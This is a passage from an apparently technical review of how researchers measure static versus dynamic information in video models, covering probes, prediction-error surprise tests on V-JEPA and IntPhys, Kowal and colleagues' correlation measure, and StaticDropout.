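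The same model trained without the arrow-of-time questions scored 50.7%. Its encoder and projector were good, so the direction was available to the language model, but the language model hadn't learned to use it for this question. This third kind of failure gives a score of about 50%, as do a weak encoder and a poor projector.

The 98.1% result is also limited as evidence of how the model handles time in general. On TVBench, where chance is 33.3%, the added training raised the score only from 41.6% to 42.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model receives just 16 frames, too few for some of the longer videos.

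### Two models that fail for different reasons

In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Molmo2-8B. Both are poor at judging how fast things move. They scored 15.7% and 30.5% on questions about speed and the frequency of repeated movements, where guessing would give 24.4%.

Luan and colleagues used 164 clips of objects that were either speeding up or slowing down. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between the two answers 52% of the time, about what chance would give. But a linear probe on the video features in the middle of its language model told the two kinds of clip apart with 84% accuracy. In Molmo2-8B, the same kind of probe reached 61% at most. With so few clips, these figures are uncertain by about seven points either way, which is too little to account for the difference.

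They then trained both models, with the vision encoders frozen, on 4,000 artificial clips designed so that the frames revealed little or nothing about the answer without their order. After training, both models chose correctly 90% of the time. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probe's accuracy on the video features hardly changed, from 84% to 87%, so the training had mainly made an existing signal available where the model produces its answer. In Molmo2-8B, accuracy rose from 61% to 86% because the language model had begun to compute something that a linear probe could not find before.

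Molmo2-8B resembles Network B. Its encoder handles each frame separately, and a linear probe of the encoder's features stayed near chance, at 53%. Yet the trained model worked out the change of speed from those same features, so they must have contained the necessary information, presumably the object's position in each frame. Before training, the model lacked the comparison between frames. Neither the low scores before training nor the matching 90% afterwards would have revealed this difference between the two models.

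### Camera motion

The same pattern appears with camera movements. Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, took one-second clips from computer-generated scenes, where the camera's exact path is known, and labelled each with up to three of 15 basic movements, such as panning left or moving forwards. When they asked a range of video language models to pick the right description from four options, most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

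They then froze the vision encoder of one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, and trained probes at several depths. Camera movement was easiest to read at block 7, the first block in which all parts of the picture exchange information, and harder to read in later blocks. They suggest that the encoder loses this information as its features become better suited to language. A probe that averaged over time instead of comparing moments did worse, so the probe itself did part of the movement detection.

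The probe classified every movement in a clip correctly 45.0% of the time. Feng, Musunuri and Su read this as a sign that the encoder represents camera motion only weakly. But they also trained a different small network on the features from block 7 to imitate a large model built for 3D scene reconstruction, and the small network reached 63.8%. The encoder was frozen in both cases, so the features contained more information about camera motion than the first probe had extracted. Using the large model itself, which works from the frames, gave 73.8%.

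### Was the criticism of the 2018 studies fair?

Kowal and colleagues made their criticism in one sentence while reviewing earlier work. It accurately describes the main results of the 2018 studies, which are scores at the output. But those studies had a different aim. Hadji and Wildes wanted to compare how well the major types of network exploit appearance and dynamics, and Ghodrati and colleagues wanted to compare ways of encoding time. A score is suitable evidence for these comparisons. Someone choosing a network to recognise smoke needs to know which one gives the right answer, and which layer detects the movement matters little.

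Both studies also examined some features, all from layers near the output. Ghodrati and colleagues plotted their networks' last-layer embeddings, and Hadji and Wildes compared the last pooling layer with the two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. But the final layers can be unrepresentative of the network. In stage 2 of InternVideo2, a probe of the last layer alone would have missed the direction that was readable in the middle layers.

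The criticism applies most strongly where the 2018 authors used scores to explain how a network works. Hadji and Wildes concluded that C3D recognises dynamic textures mainly by their appearance. Ghodrati and colleagues attributed C3D's poor arrow-of-time result to its learning correlations between frames. But C3D's early layers may have detected movement that its later layers did not use, which would have produced the same scores.

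The tasks themselves are still useful. Han and colleagues learned a good deal by scoring one of Ghodrati and colleagues' three tasks, the arrow of time, at each layer. But even a layer-by-layer score doesn't measure how much of a layer responds to static information and how much to dynamic information, which is what Kowal and colleagues were asking. In Network B, one of the two units in the first layer is enough to tell whether the light was on in frame one. If that layer had a thousand units and only one of them copied the first frame, a linear probe would still score 100%.

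## Why do some proxy tasks require training on a particular dataset, and what does that change?

A network trained to recognise a set of actions outputs one score for each action. It has no score for "turbulence" or "true future frame", so researchers can't test it on either proxy task until they have trained at least a new final layer on labelled examples of that task.

Kowal and colleagues' second criticism is that some proxy tasks require training on a particular dataset, which "prevents evaluating the effect of the training dataset". The only study they cite for this is Hadji and Wildes's on dynamic textures. In their own work, they mostly examined already trained networks from a public collection, without changing them.

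The criticism also applies to future frame selection, since Ghodrati and colleagues trained all three of their networks on the task.

Hadji and Wildes took this furthest by training every learned network in their main comparison from scratch. Their scores therefore can't show, for example, what a C3D already trained on sports videos had learned from those videos.

### How much does the training data matter?

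Hadji and Wildes provide the evidence in a second experiment. They trained each design on UCF101's action labels, the Dynamic Texture DataBase's dynamics labels, or its appearance labels. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on features from the last pooling layer to sort YUVL clips into five movement classes. The Dynamic Texture DataBase contains no clips from YUVL.

| Accuracy on YUVL, five classes | Trained on UCF101 | Trained on dynamics labels | Trained on appearance labels |
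|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 61.4% | 83.3% | 82.2% |
| RGB stream | 63.6% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| Flow stream | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| MSOE stream | 80.0% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| MSOE-two-stream | 80.8% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Flow stream's lead over C3D | 23.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

When the networks are trained on the dynamics labels instead of UCF101, the flow stream's lead over C3D shrinks from 23.4 points to about 4.5, nearly all because C3D improves. The flow stream varies by less than three points, possibly because a fixed algorithm computes the flow in advance and leaves less for the network to learn. Flow leads MSOE, the other motion stream, by 4.8 points after training on UCF101 but trails it by 1.5 after training on the dynamics labels. The standard error of each score is between one and two points, so the 1.5-point difference could be chance. But a researcher who had only the UCF101 results would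 have recommended optical flow, the input that Hadji and Wildes argue against.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the paper's claim that C3D recognises dynamic textures mainly by appearance. C3D is slightly behind the RGB stream, which processes single frames, after training on UCF101, but 15.2 points ahead after training on the dynamics labels. Although the two networks scored almost the same on the Dynamic Texture DataBase itself, that lead is hard to explain unless C3D had learned something about movement.

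The choice of videos mattered far more than the choice of labels. Replacing UCF101 with dynamic textures raised C3D's score by more than 20 points, while switching between the two sets of labels changed it by 1.1. Hadji and Wildes write that training on the dynamics labels gave the best result for every design. The one exception is the flow stream on a six-class version of YUVL, which reached 87.3% after training on UCF101 and 86.9% after training on the dynamics labels. The dynamics labels beat the appearance labels for all five networks on all three versions of YUVL, so the labels probably have a real but small effect.

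The labels have the opposite effect on another test set, YUP++, which has 1,200 videos of 20 kinds of scene that differ mostly in appearance. All five networks did slightly better on it after training on the appearance labels. The RGB stream rose from 63.5% after training on UCF101 to 79.9%, a much larger gain than on YUVL. It had been 5.4 points behind the flow stream and finished 2.9 points ahead. C3D scored 78.1%, a little below the RGB stream, so its large lead on YUVL doesn't mean its features are better for every task.

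About half of the YUP++ videos have a moving camera. After training on the appearance labels, the flow stream scored 90.6% on videos with a still camera and 65.8% on those with a moving one, while the RGB stream fell only from 82.0% to 76.2%. Which stream scores higher therefore depends on the test videos as well as the training videos.

Finally, Hadji and Wildes fine-tuned pretrained networks. C3D had been pretrained on a large collection of sports videos, and the RGB half of MSOE-two-stream on photographs. After fine-tuning on the dynamics labels, C3D reached 89.1% on the five YUVL classes and MSOE-two-stream reached 91.1%, both below SOE-Net's 95.6%. MSOE-two-stream led C3D by 19.4 points after training on UCF101, 7.4 after training from scratch on dynamic textures, and 2.0 after fine-tuning.

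### When is equal training the right control?

Training every design on the same dataset is the right control for comparing what designs can learn, but the result holds only for that dataset. The gap between C3D and optical flow was 23.4 points in one such comparison and 4.4 points in another, so it makes little sense to speak of a single difference between them.

Equal training is the wrong control for studying what a particular model has learned, because retraining replaces the weights the researcher wanted to understand, and fine-tuning alters them.

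Kowal and colleagues are therefore right about the main comparison, but "prevents" is too strong for the whole study. The YUVL experiment can measure the effect of the training dataset because the networks stay frozen while a linear classifier learns the new classes. The same procedure would work on published networks with different training histories, though the classifier would still need a labelled dataset.

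### Using a model's own prediction error as the answer

A model that predicts video can be tested without any task training, using the violation-of-expectation method from infant psychology. Psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If the infants look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that they expected something else. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, using prediction error instead of looking time.

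Besides its encoder, V-JEPA has a predictor, the part that estimates the features of hidden video during training. The test uses both parts unchanged.

1. Take a window of C + M frames, typically 16, and encode the first C of them.
2. Have the predictor estimate the features of the remaining M frames.
3. Encode the whole window with a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder, and keep the features of the last M frames.
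4. Measure the distance between the two, S(t) = ‖p(f(first C frames)) − g(whole window)‖₁, where f and g are the two encoders, p is the predictor, and only the M future frames count. This distance is called the surprise.
5. Move the window forward two frames at a time and average S(t) over the video. In a matched pair, the video with the higher average counts as the impossible one.

The method depends on well-matched pairs, because a busy video is harder to predict than a quiet one whatever the physics. IntPhys, a simulated benchmark, therefore groups its videos in fours. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with a ball rolling down a path. The ball has to change course if a brick blocks the path and continue if nothing does. Showing both outcomes in both settings gives two possible and two impossible videos, with each outcome possible in only one setting.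 A model whose error is always higher for a ball that changes course gets one pair right and the other wrong, and so scores 50%.

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, which test whether objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 untrained copies of the network with random weights. These are a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because some GRASP pairs contain accidental cues that even random features can detect. On GRASP's support questions, the untrained networks averaged 58.4%, while a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1%. On solidity, collision and colour, the trained networks were not significantly better than the untrained ones.

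The IntPhys result also holds on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 videos for each of the three properties. V-JEPA's error rate was below 0.3% on every property. It rose to between 19 and 30% when the model had to judge each video on its own, but people recruited online did slightly worse, with error rates of 24 to 38%.

### Changing the training data without changing the test

This test requires no new labels or weights, so Garrido and colleagues could address the criticism by training the same V-JEPA design on different video collections and giving every version the same test. The version trained only on Something-Something scored close to chance on IntPhys. The version trained on Kinetics did better, and the one trained on HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos, did best.

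HowTo100M is also by far the largest of the three, so the researchers cut it down to 128 hours of video. The model still scored above 70% on every property. Something-Something has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, which probably adds up to at least as much footage, so quantity doesn't explain its poor result. That result is odd because Something-Something is the collection most concerned with movement.

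The test involves some tuning. On GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length C that gave the best score for each property. They describe the results as the best the model can achieve, and report that fixing C at two frames had only a minor effect on V-JEPA. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used two context frames throughout and measured 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, 15 points lower than Garrido and colleagues' result. The choice of context length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Garrido and colleagues had retrained V-JEPA with a different kind of position code, so the two studies may not have tested the same network.

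### Why did the scores collapse on IntPhys 2?

IntPhys 2 keeps the groups of four but replaces the simple scenes with photorealistic ones. It has 1,416 videos, including 344 whose answers are not public. Objects pass out of sight in every scene, often because the camera turns away, and stay hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks.

| Accuracy (chance 50%) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
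|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set scores overstate the models' typical performance, because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run out of about a dozen settings. They suggest that the models can't remember hidden objects for long enough. The table also weakens the earlier study's conclusion that prediction in a learned feature space is the key to good performance, because Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues count as a pixel-prediction model, reached 85.4% on the original IntPhys.

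Scores this close to chance are of little use for studying training data. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that more or different visual data may not be enough, but a test that all the models fail can't show whether one kind of data is better than another. They also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos and found nearly the same curve for the possible and impossible video in each pair, so small random differences could determine which video had the higher average.

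### Is the error about physics at all?

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a test that separates physical possibility from movement. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap. Over 256 variations of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, in both settings. The error was therefore higher for the impossible outcome over the gap but for the possible outcome on the platform, which means it depended on the ball's path rather than on whether anything was there to hold it up.

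They also set a fixed threshold above which a clip counted as impossible. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip where the ball came to rest on the solid platform.

This doesn't explain the 98% on IntPhys, because in groups of four, a model that merely had trouble predicting one kind of movement would score about 50%. The problem could partly explain the scores near 50% on IntPhys 2, and it is serious for anyone who applies the method to pairs without this balance. *LeWorldModel* (2026) may be an example. It reports that the model's error was higher when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rises when an object merely changes colour.

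Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, asked whether the error occurs in the right place. They marked where and when each violation becomes visible, and compared the error inside the marked regions with the average error over the whole picture. For one V-JEPA model, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs, but this is less concerning because the model was at an early stage of training and neither measure did better than chance. The model trained on the children's videos provides clearer evidence of a problem. On one set of questions about continuous motion, its accuracy was about 80% using the whole picture and 54% using only the marked regions, so much of its apparent success must have come from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening.

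Video generators have a similar problem. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 diffusion models, which create videos by removing noise step by step. The researchers added the same noise to a physically possible video and an impossible one, then checked which the model restored with less error. Even the best model, Hunyuan T2V, restored the impossible video with less error 43.6% of the time, averaged over 12 kinds of scene. For waving cloth, an older model, ModelScope, did so 84.3% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about how cloth moves should do so about half the time, so some other property of the impossible clips must have made them easier to restore. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible interactions can be visually simpler than possible ones.

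### What prediction error leaves out

The method works only for models that make predictions. C3D and SlowFast were trained to name actions, so they have no predictor and no prediction error to measure. Bordes and colleagues mention one attempt to test action recognition networks by measuring how unusual impossible videos are for them. That attempt found no evidence of understanding.

It also doesn't address the first criticism, about intermediate layers. The surprise depends on the encoder's final features and on the predictor, so it can't locate the layer at which information about solid objects appears or disappears. A low score can come from an encoder that lacks this information or from a predictor that doesn't use it. Hristov and colleagues found that a linear probe on an intermediate layer of V-JEPA 2 could separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with about 58% accuracy.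 That result is modest, and it doesn't show whether the information in that layer influences the model's predictions.

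## How can static and dynamic information be measured inside the network?

Kowal and colleagues test what a unit responds to by changing one kind of information in a video while keeping the other fixed. If the unit's output barely changes when the frames are shuffled, it can't depend much on their order. The same reasoning applies to changes in colour and texture. The measurement needs no labels or further training, so it works on any layer of an unmodified published network. This addresses both of their criticisms of proxy tasks.

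### The idea came from still images

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, wanted to translate a layer's activations into separate parts, each standing for one concept, such as the colour of a digit. They sized each part by taking pairs of images that shared its concept and measuring how strongly each unit's output for one image correlated with its output for the other. Concepts with higher correlations got larger parts.

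*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to shape and texture by repainting photographs with five textures. Two versions of one photograph in different textures share the same shapes, and two different photographs repainted with one texture share that texture. In ResNet-50, an image network with 2,048 units in its last stage, the method assigned 349 units to shape and 692 to texture. When the network was trained on repainted images instead, where texture is no help, the method assigned 536 units to shape and 477 to texture.

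That is the expected direction, but their method also assigned 276 shape units to BagNet-9. This looks odd because BagNet-9, a variant of the same network, processes a picture only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it can hardly represent the outline of a bird. The result comes from the formula, which Kowal and colleagues adopted for video.

### Making pairs of videos

For networks that recognise actions, the procedure has five steps.

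1. Repaint each test video in several styles, which changes colour, brightness and texture but leaves the movement alone. Repainting every frame separately would make the result flicker, and flicker is dynamic information, so Kowal and colleagues chose a program that produces less of it.
2. Form a dynamic pair from one video in two styles. The two versions share their dynamics and differ in static information.
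3. Form a static pair from two copies of a video in one style, with the frames shuffled. The copies contain the same pictures in a different order.
4. Run both videos of each pair through the network and average every unit's output over the clip, which leaves one number per unit and video.
5. For each unit *i*, correlate the numbers for the first videos with those for the second videos across all pairs of one kind: s(i) = Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var z₁(i) · Var z₂(i)).

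A correlation of 1 means that the two outputs rise and fall together from one pair to the next. Islam and colleagues relate the correlation ρ to the mutual information between the two outputs, which is at least −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits if the outputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This lower bound is about 1.7 bits for a correlation of 0.95 but only 0.1 bits for 0.37.

### Summing up a layer

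Kowal and colleagues summarise a layer in two ways. The layer-wise measure combines all units into a score S for each kind of pair, then converts the scores into shares:

share(F) = exp(S(F)) / [exp(S(static)) + exp(S(dynamic)) + exp(S(identical))].

The third score comes from comparing each video with itself and is set to 1. The resulting share is described as the percentage of units that encode the factor.

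The printed formula sums the correlations of all the units, but the published shares make sense only if S is their average. In a layer with hundreds of strongly correlated units, the sum would be in the hundreds and one share would be near 100%. An average also fits the score of 1 for identical videos.

SlowOnly, the slow branch of SlowFast trained by itself, shows how to read the shares. After training on Kinetics-400, its last layer has a dynamic share of 21.4% and a static share of 38.4%, which leaves 40.2% for the identical pairs. Solving the formula for the scores gives

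S(static) = 1 + ln(38.4 / 40.2) ≈ 0.95 and S(dynamic) = 1 + ln(21.4 / 40.2) ≈ 0.37.

So the average unit changes very little with shuffling but a great deal when the style changes. The shares understate this contrast. If the dynamic correlation were zero, the formula would still give a dynamic share of about 16%, because exp(0) is 1. If both correlations were perfect, each share would be 33.3%, so the shares are not counts of units.

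This also explains the 276 shape units of BagNet-9. By the same arithmetic, that count corresponds to an average shape correlation of about −0.2, so the average unit showed no sign of encoding shape. A pure texture detector would produce a slightly negative value, since the two images in a shape pair never have the same texture.

The unit-wise measure does count. It looks at each unit's two correlations separately and compares them with a threshold of 0.5.

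| Correlation across static pairs | Correlation across dynamic pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | static |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | dynamic |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | joint |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | residual |

By this count, the last layer of SlowOnly contains only static and joint units, so a layer can have a dynamic share of 21.4% without any specifically dynamic units.

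### Most networks lean towards static information

Kowal and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers trained on Kinetics-400, nearly all of which they downloaded pretrained. In the extended study, every single-stream network had a larger static share than dynamic share at every layer they measured. Most three-dimensional convolutional networks also had dynamic shares close to that of C2D, a network with two-dimensional filters. Because these filters never span two frames, C2D serves as a baseline, much as single-frame models did for benchmark scores, and a dynamic share similar to C2D's is not evidence that a network detects movement.

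In the two transformers tested, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network, then levelled off or fell slightly, a pattern that measuring only the last layer would have missed.

SlowFast was the exception. Its fast branch contained many dynamic units, and more of them when trained with the slow branch than when trained alone (as a network called FastOnly). The connections between the branches raised the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 points as early as the second of five stages, so they appear to pass dynamic information to it. Even at thresholds as high as 0.8, FastOnly and the fast branch were still the only ones with specifically dynamic units.

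Why the fast branch differs is less clear. In his doctoral dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, Kowal (2025) reports that varying FastOnly's input between four and 64 frames had no noticeable effect. FastOnly's small size may matter more. It has 0.6 million weights, compared with SlowOnly's 32.5 million, so it has less capacity for detailed appearance.

Kowal and colleagues found a lean towards static information not only in action recognition networks but also in networks that outline the main moving object in a video. These receive one frame and an optical flow image, so they need different pairs from those used for action recognition. A dynamic pair keeps the flow and changes the style of the frame, while a static pair keeps the frame and randomly alters the direction and speed of the flow. Most of the layers that combine the two inputs leaned static, though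 the early ones less so. In a version of the FusionSeg network trained on the DAVIS dataset, the dynamic share fell from 34.0% in the early combining layer to 27.8% in the late one, while the static share rose from 25.9% to 30.1%.

### Does Diving48 require dynamics?

To check whether Diving48 tests movement as its makers intended, Kowal and colleagues compared networks trained on it with networks trained on Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2. The table adds the average correlations implied by their shares.

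| Network and training data | Dynamic share | Static share | Implied dynamic correlation | Implied static correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
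| FastOnly, Something-Something | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

They concluded that Diving48 leads a network to capture about as much dynamic information as Kinetics-400 does, and that Something-Something is the better test. The dynamic shares fit this, but the correlations complicate it. SlowOnly's dynamic correlation is nearly the same for all three datasets, and its dynamic share rises only because its static correlation falls. FastOnly's dynamic correlation is highest after training on Kinetics-400.

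The share for SlowOnly on Something-Something is also uncertain. It is 28.2% in the original 2022 paper, about five points higher than on Diving48, but 23.6% in the extended version, only half a point higher.

Networks trained on different datasets were also tested on different videos. Kowal and colleagues measured the Kinetics networks on repainted videos from ActivityNet, a smaller collection of similar actions, but measured the Diving48 and Something-Something networks on repainted videos from their own datasets. A difference between rows may therefore come from the test videos instead of the training. This matters particularly for Diving48. Correlation depends on how much a unit's output varies between videos, and dives look so alike that a small disturbance from repainting or shuffling can outweigh that variation. Both of FastOnly's correlations are low there, as this would predict.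 Dynamic texture recognition had been criticized for a similar problem, because it prevented researchers from isolating the effect of the training data. Testing all the networks on the same videos would have avoided the problem here.

Retraining gives better evidence and doesn't rely on correlations. Kowal and colleagues started from networks trained on Kinetics-400, then trained and tested them on each dataset with the frames shuffled. Accuracy dropped fairly little on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 but much more on Something-Something. A network can therefore classify many dives without the frames in order. It might still reconstruct part of the order from the diver's poses, so the result doesn't prove that Diving48 needs no dynamics.

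### What do joint units respond to?

Kowal and colleagues say that joint units encode both static and dynamic information. But these units may instead respond to features that both kinds of pair share, because both come from a single underlying video. Repainting changes a diver's texture, for example, but both repainting and shuffling leave the outline. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue that repainting still removes enough appearance to make the comparison useful.

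A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose a unit's output varies between videos for three reasons: texture, frame order, and whatever survives both changes, such as shape. Call their shares of the variation *t*, *o* and *h*, with t + o + h = 1. Static pairs preserve texture and shape, so the static correlation is about t + h. Dynamic pairs preserve frame order and shape, so the dynamic correlation is about o + h. With the averages for SlowOnly on Kinetics-400,

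h = 0.95 + 0.37 − 1 = 0.32 and o = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

On these assumptions, only about 0.05 of the dynamic correlation of 0.37 depends on the order of the frames. The influences on real units don't just add up, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the similarity between C2D and the three-dimensional networks supports the same conclusion.

The calculation also changes what the labels mean. A unit that responded only to texture and frame order, and equally to both, would have two correlations of about 0.5. To exceed 0.5 on both, a unit has to respond to something that stays the same when the texture or frame order changes, such as shape, so many joint units may be shape detectors.

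Residual units are just as ambiguous. Diving48 produces a noticeable number of them, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that factors beyond static and dynamic information are involved. But by their definitions, all information is either static or dynamic. A residual unit might instead depend on both kinds together. For example, a unit that responds only to an orange flicker could fail both tests, because repainting removes the orange and shuffling disrupts the flicker. The similarity of the dives could also produce residual units.

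Shuffling also leaves some dynamic information intact. A unit that measures how much successive frames differ will respond strongly to a clip of fast movement whether or not its frames are shuffled, since shuffled frames also differ from one another. It would have a high static correlation even though no single frame could activate it.

The static correlation alone may be the safest figure to take from the method. When it is as low as FastOnly's 0.25 on Something-Something, shuffling the frames has clearly changed what the layer computes, which would not happen if the network ignored their order.

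### When the balance forms during training

Most networks reached their final static and dynamic shares within the first half of training. On Something-Something, both branches of SlowFast soon became more dynamic than static, while the two shares stayed roughly balanced throughout training in the single-stream I3D.

The pattern was less regular in VisTR, a transformer that tracks and outlines several objects. In the last layer of its decoder, the dynamic share rose by more than four points during the first pass through the data, then declined. A final measurement would have missed this temporary rise.

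### Does the network use what the units hold?

A unit can correlate with movement even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Kowal states that the method identifies information that is present but may not show what later layers use. To address this limit, he and his colleagues removed units by setting their output to zero.

In the last layer of a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something, removing the most dynamic 70% of units lowered accuracy by about five points more than removing the same number of static units, so the dynamic units contribute to the network's predictions.

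A similar test on MATNet, a network for outlining moving objects, used videos of camouflaged animals that are hard to see unless they move. In each layer tested, removing units of the dominant kind reduced performance the most. Removing the most static 40% of units from the fourth combining layer reduced performance to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that static units encode only appearance, since appearance reveals so little in these videos. The static units may encode shape or position, or the later layers may stop working without them.

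The comparison with random removal is weaker for MATNet than for SlowFast. For MATNet, Kowal and colleagues drew the "random" units from those least associated with the layer's dominant factor, because removing truly random units from the middle layers often did a lot of damage. This made it easier for the targeted units to look important.

### Training a network away from static information

If static units can be identified, they can also be discouraged. Kowal and colleagues did this with StaticDropout, a variation on ordinary dropout.

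1. Shuffle the frames of each training video to form a static pair.
2. Compute each unit's correlation S(i) across these pairs, and update it every 30 training steps.
3. Choose the units to switch off with probabilities p(i) = exp(S(i)) / Σ exp(S(k)), so that more static units drop out more often.
4. At the end, train briefly without any dropout.

The preference is mild. A unit with a correlation of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a correlation of zero.

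The method was tested on Something-Something and Something-Else. Something-Else rearranges the same videos so that each action involves different objects in training and testing. A network that has learned to associate an action with particular objects should do worse on Something-Else.

| Dropout (ResNet-50 with 3D filters) | Something-Something accuracy | Dynamic units | Something-Else accuracy | Dynamic units |
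|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.18% | 10.7% | 49.43% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 54.55% | 18.2% | 49.79% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.1 | 55.19% | 56.9% | 50.38% | 34.2% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.3 | 54.55% | 53.6% | 51.16% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.5 | 54.01% | 80.0% | 50.06% | 51.4% |

The number of dynamic units rose steeply, partly because the training penalises the same correlation that the measure uses afterwards. The networks also became worse at classifying shuffled videos, which is a somewhat more independent sign that the training worked.

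The gains in accuracy were small, at most 0.6 points over ordinary dropout on Something-Something and 1.4 on Something-Else. A different random start could produce a change of that size. But the gain on Something-Else was concentrated in the rare actions, averaging between four and five points over the 15 to 50 rarest classes, with a loss of about one point or less on the most common ones. That makes sense if only the common classes have enough examples for the network to learn which objects usually appear in them.

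With 80% dynamic units, the network did slightly worse on Something-Something than it did without dropout. Having more dynamic units evidently does not improve performance by itself, as Kowal and colleagues also conclude.

### Finding camouflaged animals

They also tried to improve RTNet, which was heavily biased toward static information. RTNet has an appearance stream and a motion stream, which pass information to each other in both directions. It combines the streams using weights that must add up to one, so giving more weight to motion means giving less to appearance. MATNet has no such constraint and passes information only from motion to appearance.

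Kowal and colleagues tried several combinations of these designs on the camouflaged animals. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Network | Weights must add up to one | Connections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionSeg, modified | no weights | none | 42.3% |
| RTNet, as published | yes | both directions | 60.7% |
| MATNet, retrained | yes | motion to appearance | 64.4% |
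| MATNet, retrained | no | motion to appearance | 67.3% |
| RTNet, retrained | no | both directions | 70.3% |

The new RTNet's reported gain of 9.9 points includes the effect of averaging its predictions over each picture and its mirror image, which the published RTNet did not do. Without this averaging, the gain is 9.6 points.

The gain still can't be attributed to a single change, because the retrained RTNet also learned from different data. Kowal and colleagues mention on their project page that leaving out pretraining on DUTS, a dataset of prominent objects in still images, was enough to give a network of this type more dynamic units. Training data also has a large effect on task performance, since MATNet scored 54.7% instead of 67.3% when they trained it without one of its two video datasets.

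In the cleaner comparison between the two MATNet rows, removing the constraint on the weights raised the score by 2.9 points, which supports the idea that the constraint hurt performance. Moving from MATNet to the retrained RTNet added another three points, but the two-way connections slightly reduced the dynamic share, especially in the last combining layers. The network that scored best on a task that depends on movement was therefore not the most dynamic one by this measure.

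### What the averages and the units leave out

Step 4 of the method averages each unit over the whole clip, which discards where and when the unit responded. If a unit tracks a ball from left to right, its average may be the same whatever the order of the frames. The unit would then count as static, although a later layer could infer the movement by comparing positions. Molmo2-8B learned to judge changes of speed from features of single frames, and those features would probably have scored as almost purely static on Kowal and colleagues' measure.

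Counting units also assumes that each unit is meaningful on its own, but a layer's units can be mixed reversibly without necessarily changing the network's outputs. Suppose a purely static unit and a purely dynamic unit of equal strength are replaced with their sum and their difference. Each new unit then has a static and a dynamic correlation of about 0.5, so the count loses one static unit and one dynamic unit. The average over the layer stays the same in this example, which is an advantage of the layer-wise measure.

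Esser and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many units, so they used their correlations only to choose the size of each part, then trained another, reversible network to separate the concepts. Kowal and colleagues kept the correlations but left out the reversible network. Their method is much simpler to apply as a result, but it depends on how each network arranges its information.

The repainted videos are another limitation because the networks learned from ordinary footage, and units that respond reliably to real skin or water may respond differently to a painted version. The Gaussian assumption is less serious for the results above, since it is needed only to convert the correlations into amounts of information, not to compare them.

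### Looking without two categories in advance

The method can only divide what it finds between two factors chosen beforehand. Other researchers have started from the network instead.

Feature visualisation creates an input that activates part of a network as strongly as possible, to show what that part responds to. In *Deep Insights into Convolutional Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2019) applied this method to two-stream action recognition networks. They found detectors for particular objects and for particular movements, and features deeper in the network that were insensitive to differences in speed. Connecting the streams led to features that combined appearance with motion.

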